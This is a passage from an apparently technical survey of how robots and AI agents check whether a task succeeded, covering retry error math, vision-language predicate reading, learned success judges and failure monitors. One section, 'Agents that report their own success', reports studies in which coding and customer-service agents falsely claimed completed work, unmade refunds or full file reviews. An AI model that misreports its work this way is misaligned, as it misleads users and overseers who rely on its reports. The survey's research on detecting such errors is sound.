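Retrying doesn't change this fraction, because every attempt has the same two probabilities. With s = 0.3 and a = b = 0.1, the two terms are 0.27 and 0.07, so the fraction is 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79. The robot needs about three attempts on average. This is much better than a single attempt without a check, which would put the cup in the sink only 30% of the time. But if a job consists of five such subgoals, the probability that all five declared successes are real is (0.27/0.34)⁵, or about 0.32.

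| s | a | b | One declared success is real | Five in a row are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Reducing missed successes to a tenth barely helps, since they mainly waste time. Reducing false successes by the same factor raises the result for five subgoals from 0.32 to 0.88. The same check is also much less reliable on a clumsy robot than on a skilful one, because a clumsy robot fails more often and so there are more failures that the check can mistake for successes.

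If the task is impossible, s is zero and every declared success is false. Suppose the cup is glued to the table. A robot with a = 0.1 that retries without limit will eventually report that the cup is in the sink, after ten attempts on average. With a limit of three attempts, the chance of a false report falls to 27%.

The formula depends on several independence assumptions:

- **Every attempt has the same chance of working.** After a missed success, this means that the robot takes the cup out and starts again. If it leaves the cup where it is and only repeats the check, the figure of 0.79 rises to 0.81.
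- **The check's errors are independent from one attempt to the next.** Suppose instead that one kitchen in ten has a reflection that makes every failure pass, and that failures never pass in the other nine. Averaged over all ten kitchens, 93% of declared successes would be real, because retrying in the nine good ones gives the check no further chances to approve a failure. In the bad kitchen, only 28% would be real.
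- **The rate *a* applies to the failures this robot actually produces.** If the detector that chose the wrong object also runs the check, it will approve many of its own mistakes. With a = 0.5, only 44% of declared successes are real, and five in a row are all real about 2% of the time.
- **The five subgoals don't affect one another.** The robot might knock the cup out of the sink while adding a plate, after the check on the cup has already passed.

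### Programs that finish without an error

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues examined robot programs written by AI coding agents. The agents wrote a program, received a report on its performance in simulation, and revised it. The failure analysis covered five tasks: hanging a wrench on a hook, packing syringes, meshing gears, inserting a USB-C plug and routing cables. Chen and colleagues ran the programs on layouts the agents had not seen and sorted the objects that ended up in the wrong state by where the failure became visible.

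Placement accounted for 49% of these failures. In 93% of the placement failures, or about 46% of all failures, the program finished without an error even though the object was misplaced. In many of the USB-C failures, for example, the plug had not gone in far enough. Placement was the largest category in every task except wrench hanging, where the motion planner's failure to find a path was more common.

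A system that used assumed effects would record these placements as successes if it counted any program that finished normally as successful. The study doesn't give a value for *a* in the retry formula, because its percentages are shares of failures rather than the chance that a program that finishes normally has failed. Some programs checked their own work, and in 7% of the failures the program ended itself after such a check. Others may have had no final check that could go wrong. The simulator also had the exact position of every object, so its checks were much more reliable than checks using a robot's camera would be.

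In one of the reports, the tool for closing the gripper returned "ok" although the robot had failed to pick up the wrench. The simulator recorded that the fingers had touched the wrench and closed around it, but that the wrench "never moved with the hand". If a grasping action in ROSPlan had returned that "ok", the knowledge base would have recorded that the robot was holding the wrench.

A check at the end can also reveal a failure without showing which action caused it. In one experiment on hanging the wrench, agents that received only the final outcome of each run kept changing the last reaching movement, although the error was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Their programs succeeded on 7% of the new layouts, compared with 90% when the report covered each skill in turn. For packing syringes, reporting only the final outcome worked better, with 90% success against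 50%, because a syringe lying across the opening of its container already shows what went wrong.

In the main comparison of coding agents, two rounds of program revision lowered the share of failures that came from perception from 11% to 7% and the share from grasping from 13% to 11%, while the share from placement rose from 31% to 39%. The revised programs failed later in the task, and more often without an error message.

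## Learned classifiers that supply the truth values

A robot that observes the effects of its actions has to turn each camera image into facts. Engineers used to write a rule or train a classifier for each predicate. Some researchers now use one general vision-language model for all predicates. They query the model about each atom separately, rather than about the whole attempt at once, and a classical planner uses the answers.

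### One cycle of reading and planning

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare this arrangement with one in which the model chooses the actions itself. For the goal in(cup, sink), the symbolic method would work like this:

1. The program lists every atom that the predicates and objects allow. It turns each one into a yes-no question and gives the questions to the model with the current image. The answers form the initial state.
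2. The planner finds a plan from that state to the goal: pick up the cup, move to the sink, place the cup.
3. Before each action, the program asks the model about the preconditions, such as "Is the cup within reach?"
4. If the answers match the action's description, the robot acts, and the program asks about the expected effects.
5. If an answer in step 3 or 4 doesn't match, the program asks about all the atoms again and makes a new plan.

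The program reads the whole state again because a failed action may have changed other things. A robot that fumbles one bowl, for example, may have knocked over another. But Merler and colleagues ran their models without randomness, so asking the same question again should produce a different answer only if the image has changed.

The planner treats every answer as certain. If the model wrongly answers yes to in(cup, sink) in step 1, the plan is empty and the robot stops before moving.

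### Blocks and households

ViPlan has two domains with 75 tasks each. In the first, the agent rearranges coloured blocks that stand in columns. The images look realistic, every block is in view, and valid moves never fail in the main experiments. The second uses the iGibson 2.0 simulator, where a robot sorts books, packs food or clears out drawers. The simulator skips the arm movements and puts each object straight into a random permitted position, so actions occasionally fail.

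Both methods can replan after every action and receive feedback when the simulator rejects an impossible action. In the household, much of the scene is out of view, so the simulator supplies the hidden facts, as truth values for the symbolic method and as sentences for the model that plans directly. A real robot would not have this information. The household images also carry labels such as "book_1" wherever two objects look alike, so neither method has to tell them apart by appearance.

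After screening 21 open models, Merler and colleagues tested the best five with four variants of each method. The average success rates were:

| Tasks | Symbolic planner with model-read predicates | Model plans directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 67% | 22% |
| Blocks, medium | 47% | 6% |
| Blocks, hard | 24% | 1% |
| **Blocks, all** | **46%** | **9%** |
| Household, simple | 11% | 58% |
| Household, medium | 1% | 27% |
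| Household, hard | 3% | 18% |
| **Household, all** | **5%** | **34%** |

When Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one, InternVL3.5 38B still solved 24% of the household tasks by direct planning, the same share as before. On the simple household tasks, its success rate rose from 44% to 64%. The written goal, the list of actions, the privileged facts and ordinary knowledge about drawers were enough. This suggests that the household results don't come from a model perceiving a room better when it plans than when it answers questions. In the block domain, blank images reduced direct planning's success rate from 16% to 4%. The symbolic method fell to zero in both domains.

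So direct planning did better in the household largely because it did not need the images. The symbolic method had to get its visible facts from the images, which the models often misread.

### Which relations the models could read

The accuracy of a single model, InternVL3 78B, shows how much the two domains differ. These figures are for the simple tasks, with the model reasoning in writing before each answer:

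| Block predicate | Correct answers | Household predicate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| leftOf | 100% | holding | 87% |
| rightOf | 100% | ontop | 75% |
| on | 100% | inside | 73% |
| inColumn | 99% | reachable | 72% |
| clear | 98% | nextto | 50% |
| | | open | 41% |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had similar trouble with household tasks. It classified "holding" correctly 86–98% of the time, depending on task difficulty, but "open" only 53–59% of the time and "reachable" only 42–63%. Newer models may do better.

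Some of these errors may be disagreements about definitions. If ViPlan kept iGibson 2.0's default 5% rule for open doors, a model that calls a barely ajar door "closed" is scored as wrong, although many people would also call it closed. Merler and colleagues also point out that "next to" and "reachable" are open to interpretation.

Plain accuracy can also overstate how well a model classifies. DeepSeek-VL2, which tended to answer no to everything, was right 91% of the time on the simple block tasks but solved none of them. With three blocks and four columns, nine of the twelve inColumn atoms are false, so "no" is usually correct. A model that always says no would score only 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false cases. Merler and colleagues measured the two kinds of case separately but published only the combined figures, so it is unclear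 how many of the errors would cause false successes and how many would cause missed ones.

### What a wrong precondition does

If the model wrongly classifies a precondition as false, the planner may be unable to find a valid plan. In one block task, the model classified the orange block as not being at the top of its column when it was. The planner could no longer move the block, so it found no valid plan and the episode ended.

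If the model wrongly classifies a precondition as true, the robot attempts an impossible action. In one household task, two windows had to be open, and one already was. The model classified that window as closed because it detected no visible gap between the panes and the frame. The planner chose to open it, and the simulator rejected the action. Nothing in the scene had changed, so the robot could repeat the attempt indefinitely. The error also meant that the model missed a part of the goal that was already achieved.

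Merler and colleagues told the model about its earlier answers and warned it that one of them was probably wrong. This made almost no difference to the success rate, which stayed at 47% for blocks and rose from 4% to 5% in the household.

The second kind of error is fairly harmless in the simulator, which leaves the scene unchanged when it rejects an action. But in a real kitchen, a robot that wrongly treats its gripper as empty may reach for a second cup and break both.

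### The chance that every reading is right

An episode can require up to 120 readings. If each one is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance that all 120 are right is *p*¹²⁰:

| Accuracy of one reading | Chance that all 120 are right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.30 |
| 98% | 0.09 |

This is only a rough guide to how many tasks a robot will complete. On the hard block tasks, four models each got 98% of their readings right, but InternVL3.5 38B solved 60% of the tasks, InternVL3 78B 56%, InternVL3.5 8B 8% and Qwen3-VL 8B 4%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because a true accuracy between 97.5% and 98.5% would give a 5% to 16% chance of getting all 120 readings right, and two models did far better than that.

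One reason is that many episodes need fewer than 120 readings. Errors also tend to occur in the same episodes. A model that misreads one colour of block may make all its mistakes in the few tasks that include that colour, so more episodes are free of errors than the formula predicts.

Some errors also do no harm. A hard block task with six blocks and four columns has 84 atoms, excluding any that pair an object with itself. Of these, 24 describe whether one column is to the left or right of another. The domain's only action never uses them, so the planner would return the same plan even if all 24 were wrong.

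Only six of the 84 atoms describe whether a block is clear (has nothing on top of it), but every move depends on one of them. On the simple tasks, with written reasoning, Cosmos-Reason2 8B got 97% of all readings right and solved 44% of the tasks, while LLaVA-OneVision 72B got 96% right and solved 4%. For "clear" alone, their accuracy was 93% and 76%, respectively. With only 25 tasks, this doesn't prove that "clear" made the difference, but an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have expected the two models to perform about equally.

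A program could work out "clear" from "on" instead of asking about it, since a block is clear if no other block is on it. Whether this helps depends on the model. With three blocks, LLaVA-OneVision 72B would need two correct "on" readings at 93% each. If the errors are independent, both would be right about 86% of the time, which is better than its 76% when asked about "clear" directly. With six blocks, InternVL3 78B would need five readings at 95% each. Under the same assumption, all five would be right only 77% of the time, compared with 99% when it was asked directly.

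### Systems that also invent the predicates

In ViPlan, people chose the predicates. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has skills, such as picking up and stacking, but no predicates. The robot tries sequences of skills and records an image before and after each skill, along with whether it succeeded. The software then looks for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one failed, that its current predicates don't distinguish. It shows this pair to GPT-5, which proposes a new predicate to explain the difference.

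GPT-5 also labels the new predicate true or false in each recorded image, guided by the predicate's name. The software keeps the predicate only if it helps to explain the whole record. This test filters out some bad proposals and tolerates a few misread images.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated kitchen on 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 impossible ones. They compared it with a planner that used predicates and action descriptions written by an expert. They also compared it with a planner that used the simulator's built-in predicates, with every truth value correct, and learned its action descriptions from experience.

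| Predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Invented by SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Built into the simulator | 79% | 22% | 42% |

The last row shows that correct truth values aren't enough. The built-in predicates described every state unambiguously, but they didn't always express what a skill required, and the planner couldn't invent new ones. Its plans for impossible goals relied on actions that would not have worked. Scores on the hard problems varied widely between runs, so the ranking there is less certain than the failure on impossible problems.

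On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper solved 77% of the problems set in its training environments. It recognised only 67% of the impossible ones and produced plans for the other third. Both figures are averages over three runs with five problems of each kind.

The system still needs a success test. Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can observe whether each skill has succeeded, and the software learns from that signal. They also prove that the learned model's error shrinks towards zero as the robot gathers experience, but the proof assumes that GPT-5 labels every image correctly, so, like the proofs that Smith discussed, it doesn't cover errors in perception.

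*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* describes UniPred, which trains a separate classifier for each invented predicate. A language model predicts how each action affects the predicate. For "holding", picking up a toy should make it true, putting the toy down should make it false, and pushing a box should not change it. A small neural network then learns from demonstrations to change its output only when the predicate should change. If the network can't fit the predicted effects, the language model receives the error score and revises its prediction. About 20 demonstrations were enough for clearing and wiping a table.

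UniPred doesn't need anyone to label images. Its success rates were two to four times those of methods that rely on foundation models (large, general pre-trained models) alone. However, the training checks only the timing of changes in a predicate's value, so a classifier can pass with a meaning that nobody intended. UniPred's designers supply the predicates in its goals, and the system learns only the intermediate concepts it needs to reach those goals.

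SkillWrapper receives each goal as an image and converts it into the predicates it has invented so far. If none of them distinguishes a cup in the sink from a cup beside the sink, a picture of a cup in the sink becomes a goal that either position satisfies.

### Stronger models and better questions

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can now accurately identify which predicates hold in an image. The model first lists the objects in the image and then the relations between them, instead of being queried about every atom. The software lets it choose only from the listed objects of the right type, so it can't output that the cup is in an object it never listed, or that the sink is in the cup if the predicate's types rule this out.

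They scored the results with F1, which falls when the model lists a false atom or omits a true one. A perfect score is 1, and a model that answered no to everything would score 0, so F1 avoids the problem that made DeepSeek-VL2 look accurate.

| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3D simulation of blocks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
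| 3D simulation of the Tower of Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Small differences in these scores had large effects on planning. In the 3D block simulation, a planner solved every problem using Flash Lite's readings and 36% using Mistral Small's.

Azirar and colleagues also ran their program on ViPlan, with Flash Lite. It solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the simple, medium and hard block tasks, compared with 100%, 100% and 68% for the best symbolic results in ViPlan's own tests. On the household tasks, it solved 92%, 88% and 40%, compared with 28%, 4% and 8% for what Azirar and colleagues give as the best earlier symbolic results. They conclude that current models "already excel at grounding" and that the main bottleneck is the lack of systematic search.

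This is convincing for blocks but much less so for households, because the program received the household states as written descriptions instead of images. It also found its plans by trying out actions in a simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do without an accurate simulation of that kitchen. The simulated kitchen images are a better test of household perception, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest predicate score on them.

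### A valid plan for the wrong goal

Some of these programs also use a model to translate the owner's request into goal atoms. If the model translates "put the cup in the sink" as in(cup, dishwasher), the planner can find a valid plan and every check can be correct, but the robot will stop with the cup in the dishwasher.

Retrying a faulty translation can make a planning problem solvable without making its description much more accurate. ViLaIn, an earlier system, uses an object detector, a captioning model and a language model to write a complete planning problem. If the planner can't solve it, the language model tries again using the error message. Azirar and colleagues reran ViLaIn with Flash Lite on photographs of blocks and allowed two retries. The share of problems the planner could solve rose from 37% to 79%, but the F1 score for predicates rose only from 0.58 to 0.62, and the score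 for goals fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. On another set of block photographs, the goal score fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

The retries don't check the scene again. They favor a description that the planner can solve, whether or not it matches the table or the request, so a count of solvable problems would show a large improvement.

### Visibility, viewpoint and the kind of relation

The models did best when everything relevant was in the picture, as in ViPlan's block domain, where every block was visible. The symbolic method solved 5% of the tasks in a setting that provided privileged information from the simulator, and a household robot without that information would face a harder task.

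Having an object in view isn't always enough to tell whether a predicate is true. A sliding window can look closed from the front when it is open, and whether a cup is reachable depends on the robot's arm as well as the camera image. The objects in the simulated kitchen were also small and hard to tell apart.

The kind of relation also matters, because "next to" has no clear boundary, whereas "in column 3" has a definite answer. Even recognising objects is harder when their names depend on a comparison. With Flash Lite and no retries, ViLaIn scored 1.00 at identifying the disks of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle by colour, but only 0.22 in a version where it had to compare their sizes.

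For in(cup, sink), the robot can improve the first two conditions by moving its camera above the basin before querying the model, much as Spot looked into cups from above. A better view won't settle whether a cup balanced on the rim counts as "in" the sink. The engineer has to decide that and state the rule in the question, because otherwise the model will apply its own boundary.

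## Learned judges of whether a task is done

An engineer can give a model an instruction and a recording and ask whether the robot succeeded, instead of asking about each atom separately. Nobody has to write predicates, so this also works for a robot whose only goal is an English sentence.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that researchers usually treat a learned judge's verdict as ground truth. When the verdict serves as a reward, a false success reinforces behaviour that failed, and the robot may learn to produce more false successes. When it is used to select training data, a false success keeps a failed attempt in the dataset as an example to copy. When a robot uses it to decide whether to retry, a false success makes the robot stop with the cup still on the draining board.

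The harm is less obvious when researchers use a judge to compare policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. Let *s* be a policy's true success rate, and let *a* and *b* be the judge's rates of false and missed success, as in the retry formula. The judge will then report a success rate of:

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a detector that recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones, so the rate at which it accepts failures, *a*, is 0.24 and the rate at which it rejects successes, *b*, is 0.09. With these rates, a policy that succeeds half the time scores 57.5% and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 77.6%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to about 20. The better policy still scores higher, but only because the example gives both policies the same error rates. If a worse policy's failures are mostly near misses,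 the detector may accept more of them, and that policy could then score higher than a better one whose failures are obvious.

Pacaud and colleagues also tested using the verifier's verdict to trigger up to three retries. In these tests, a real robot arm put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. The verifier checked both the plan and each action.

| Verifier | Successes, normal conditions | Successes when a person moved or swapped objects |
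|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General model without extra training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In normal conditions the robot did slightly worse with the untrained verifier than with none, although a difference of six runs could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the verifier probably rejected sound plans or finished work, which the robot then spoiled. False successes can't explain a drop, because a verifier that approved everything would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged.

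### Thirteen detectors on fourteen collections

Most tests of these judges use recordings from a single project, with one robot, one camera position and one way of producing failures. Navasardyan and colleagues instead gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, twelve with real robots and two simulated, and kept the original teams' labels. Three quarters of the failures were unplanned, and the rest were staged or made by altering recordings of successful attempts.

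Thirteen models judged the attempts. Some of the results, in balanced accuracy, were:

| Model | Type | Mean over sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |

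All five purpose-built detectors scored below every general model except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was trained from, though for two the difference was 0.003 or less.

In the assembly recordings, a person steers a robot arm that fits parts onto a standard test board. Only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is properly seated. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through some of the errors and concluded that models usually notice when the robot handles the wrong object, but miss slipped grasps, grippers that close on nothing and objects released in the wrong place. They present this as an impression and followed no fixed protocol. Guardian's own tests partly support it. The detector caught 85% of failures that involved the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state, such as a cup set down beside the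 sink.

The written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it suggests that it judges a task successful unless it finds proof of failure. In one recording, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and the model returned "success". In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the model's reasoning described an apple inside it.

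Other judges are biased toward reporting failure rather than success. RoboFAC-7B, for example, classified nearly every attempt as a failure. Because the direction of the bias varies, an engineer has to measure it for each model.

More reasoning seems unlikely to fix these mistakes. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, though this may be because harder cases prompt longer reasoning. When Pacaud and colleagues had a person trace Guardian's errors on three test sets, between 68% and 93% began with a wrong description of the images, which further reasoning has little chance of correcting.

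Cropping the images helped somewhat. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the instruction, had it draw a box around the region needed to judge the outcome, and showed the judge only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated data source, fell by 4.5 on a source where a real arm moved items between bins, and rose only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly.

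### Why higher scores can also be right

RoboFAC's developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%, much higher than the balanced accuracy of 0.51. Navasardyan and colleagues explain the difference using a subset of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same project. RoboFAC-7B classified all 30 failures correctly but only two of the successes. The developers' test set contained 960 failures and 244 successes. At the same error rates, the detector would classify all 960 failures and about 16 successes correctly, for an accuracy of 81%. Always answering "failure" would give an accuracy of 79.7%.

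About 87% of the examples behind Guardian's 91% and 76% figures come from two test sets that Pacaud and colleagues built with the same failure generator as the training data. To make failures from real-robot recordings, the generator takes a successful attempt and either changes the instruction or replaces the last image with the first. Failures made this way never include a peg that stops just short of its hole.

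*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar drop. Chen trained a general vision-language model on 52,598 recordings, including some of the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. He then tested it on other attempts by the same type of arm and on attempts from laboratories absent from the robot training data.

| Detector | Familiar data | Other data | Its base model on the other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.74 and 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
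| RoboJev | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The Guardian row uses FailBench's scores on two sources from Guardian's developers and on the other eleven sources. In both cases, the extra training gave no advantage on unfamiliar data.

RoboJev also returns a probability, which a robot could compare with a threshold such as 0.95. On the SO-101, its probabilities differed from observed success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. For the unfamiliar laboratories, the average difference was 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low. A threshold chosen on one robot would therefore give a different error rate on another.

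Newer general models may do better than those in FailBench. The best model in FailBench scored 0.78, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93% in Chen's study with only four images per attempt. Both studies drew on ArmnetBench, a collection of SO-101 attempts, but their samples differ. FailBench kept only attempts by the most successful of seven policies, whose failures may be harder to spot. On the unfamiliar laboratories, GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, GPT-6.1 Sol 79% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%.

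Both studies also leave out unclear cases, which a robot in a kitchen has to decide about too. Chen had a person label 200 clips that robot owners had published, and 65 were too ambiguous to score. RoboJev got 93% of the other 135 right. FailBench excludes attempts that the original teams had rated as partial or nearly complete.

### Watching the policy instead of the result

Some detectors don't check for the result. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals to monitor a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

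One signal measures how unusual the network's internal state is. Before it outputs a movement, the network computes a list of numbers *f*, its last-layer features. Seligmann and colleagues run the network once over its training data and record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, which describes how they vary together. While the robot works, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

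d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives d² = 9. The network plans several movements at a time, so the software calculates a distance for each and uses the largest.

The other signal is consistency between successive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each planned sequence before the network plans again, so the end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. Persistent disagreement in the overlap suggests that the policy is failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold.

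Calibrating the system requires the policy's training data for the task, which may be unavailable, and a set of calibration runs to set the two thresholds. It doesn't require examples of failure. The pass over the training data took about an hour for one task, and the monitoring slowed the policy by roughly 2% or less. Such thresholds are reliable only to the extent that the calibration runs resemble later use. Navasardyan and colleagues mention that some detectors of this kind lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting or new objects.

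Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies on six real tasks. They scored failure detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 only if the detector rates every failed run as more suspicious than every successful one. Scores ranged from 0.63 for one policy on a task with cups to 1.00 for the other policy on a toy-kitchen-style sequence of steps.

VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the policy behaves normally, such as when it confidently stops or ignores the instruction. If the kitchen robot moves smoothly but puts the cup on the draining board instead of in the sink, both signals may stay low. The system can warn that an attempt is going wrong, but it can't replace a goal test because it never checks whether the cup is in the sink.

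### Agents that report their own success

In many AI agents, the model that does a task also judges whether it is complete, and ends the task by reporting that it is. *RUIBench* (2026) measured how often this judgement was wrong in coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code reported completion in 82% of its failed attempts and Codex in 71%. The agents made most of these false reports without looking at the scene again (70% for Claude Code and 92% for Codex). A fresh judge that received only the final images the agent already had recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the images often contained enough evidence to show that the claim was false. A judge that rejected every claim would score 100% on this measure, because it covers only false claims.

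Feedback on individual actions helped little. Telling the agent which actions had failed lowered the share of failed attempts in which it claimed completion from 87.5% to 81%. Automatic retries lowered this share to 75% but did not raise the success rate.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) reports lower figures for a similar set-up, between 15% and 34% of failed attempts. Some attempts ran out of time or budget before the agent made any claim, which lowers the rate.

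Agents can also fail to recognise success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 simulated episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only four episodes.

False success is also common in purely digital work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. An agent might tell a customer that it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no refund. Of the failed conversations, 45% in airline support and 47% in retail ended with a false claim of this kind. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system, the figure was 3%. Independent checking may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed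 in other ways.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of these runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 runs. It claimed a complete review in 39 of these, disclosed the gap in 13 and didn't mention it in one. The agent could have reported correctly without further observation, because its own record of commands showed which files it had opened.

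### What plays the part of perception in software

A coding agent observes its work through text, such as file contents, command output and test results. This text contains far less noise than a camera image. If the goal is "all tests pass", the goal test can be almost perfect. But the user usually wants a working feature, and the tests cover only part of that.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done". The user's pull request followed a branch in another copy of the project, so the push did not update it, and the test results could not reveal this mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the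 developer got an error when trying to add an IP address because the database lacked the necessary column.

A result can also be out of date if the agent changes its work after checking it. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports against their records and found nine that the evidence did not support. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task, and in several it vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

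Agents that operate a computer through its screen depend on screenshots, which show only part of the computer's state. A document may display new text that hasn't been saved, for example. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the record of what the agent did, the current screen, and stored data such as files and databases. Its verifier chooses which of these to inspect. It accepts the contents of a file read after the action as evidence, but treats the agent's completion message only as a claim to check.

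They compared this verifier with a model that judged the recording and with checking scripts that a model wrote for each task. The table gives the share of failed runs that each accepted as successes:

| Tasks | Model judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15% | 17% | 8% |
| Desktop computer | 28% | 26% | 14% |
| Scientific software | 25% | 22% | 5% |

The scripts made about as many mistakes as the judge even though they read exact data, partly because a script written without first exploring the application can check the wrong place. VeriCUA's error rates are lower partly because it gives no verdict in 18% to 30% of runs.

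Judges of long recordings can have similar overall scores but make very different errors. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions so a recording could show competent work on the wrong request. On the harder examples, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording accepted 72% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, accepted 94% of the successes and rejected 62% of the failures. Their balanced accuracies were 81% and 78%. If half the recordings in a training collection were failures, about 12% of those GPT-5.5 accepted would be failures, compared with 29% for Qwen.

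The wording of an agent's report can mislead a judge too. In Advani's tests, older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher completion ratings to conversations with phrases like "successfully updated", regardless of what had happened. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced such errors on web tasks by writing the success criteria before the judge saw the attempt and then selecting the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Their verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed attempts, while two earlier judges accepted at least 22% and at least 45%.

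Reading back the stored record is a more direct check. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) tested a program from his company, OpenAdapt.AI, that does this after an agent saves or submits something. On 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, the share that ended in an unnoticed error fell from 62% to 2%. But the program passed 45 of the 52 to a person, including 17 in which the agent had done the work correctly.

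## Learned symbols that obey the rules but mean something else

Engineers can also train a predicate's classifier as part of a larger system, by checking only the system's final answers. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network turns an image into named concepts, such as *pedestrian* and *red_light*, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer, such as "stop". During training, the software compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the network. Usually nobody marks which images contain pedestrians, because labelling every concept is expensive.

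A network can misread concepts in a consistent way that never produces a wrong answer in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, calls this a reasoning shortcut. Random misreadings, by contrast, would show up as wrong answers.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The main example is a car with a dashboard camera. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Either concept alone is enough to make the car stop, so the network can swap them, labeling pedestrians *red_light* and red lights *pedestrian*. It can also merge them, so that *red_light* covers both and *pedestrian* is never true. In either case the car makes every training decision correctly.

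Suppose the manufacturer then puts the same network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In view | Everyday rule, all networks | Emergency, intended concepts | Emergency, swapped | Emergency, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | **Go** | **Go** |
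| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

More everyday driving data would not have revealed the fault, even if it had included all four kinds of scene. The car also gives wrong explanations, reporting a red light when it stops for a pedestrian.

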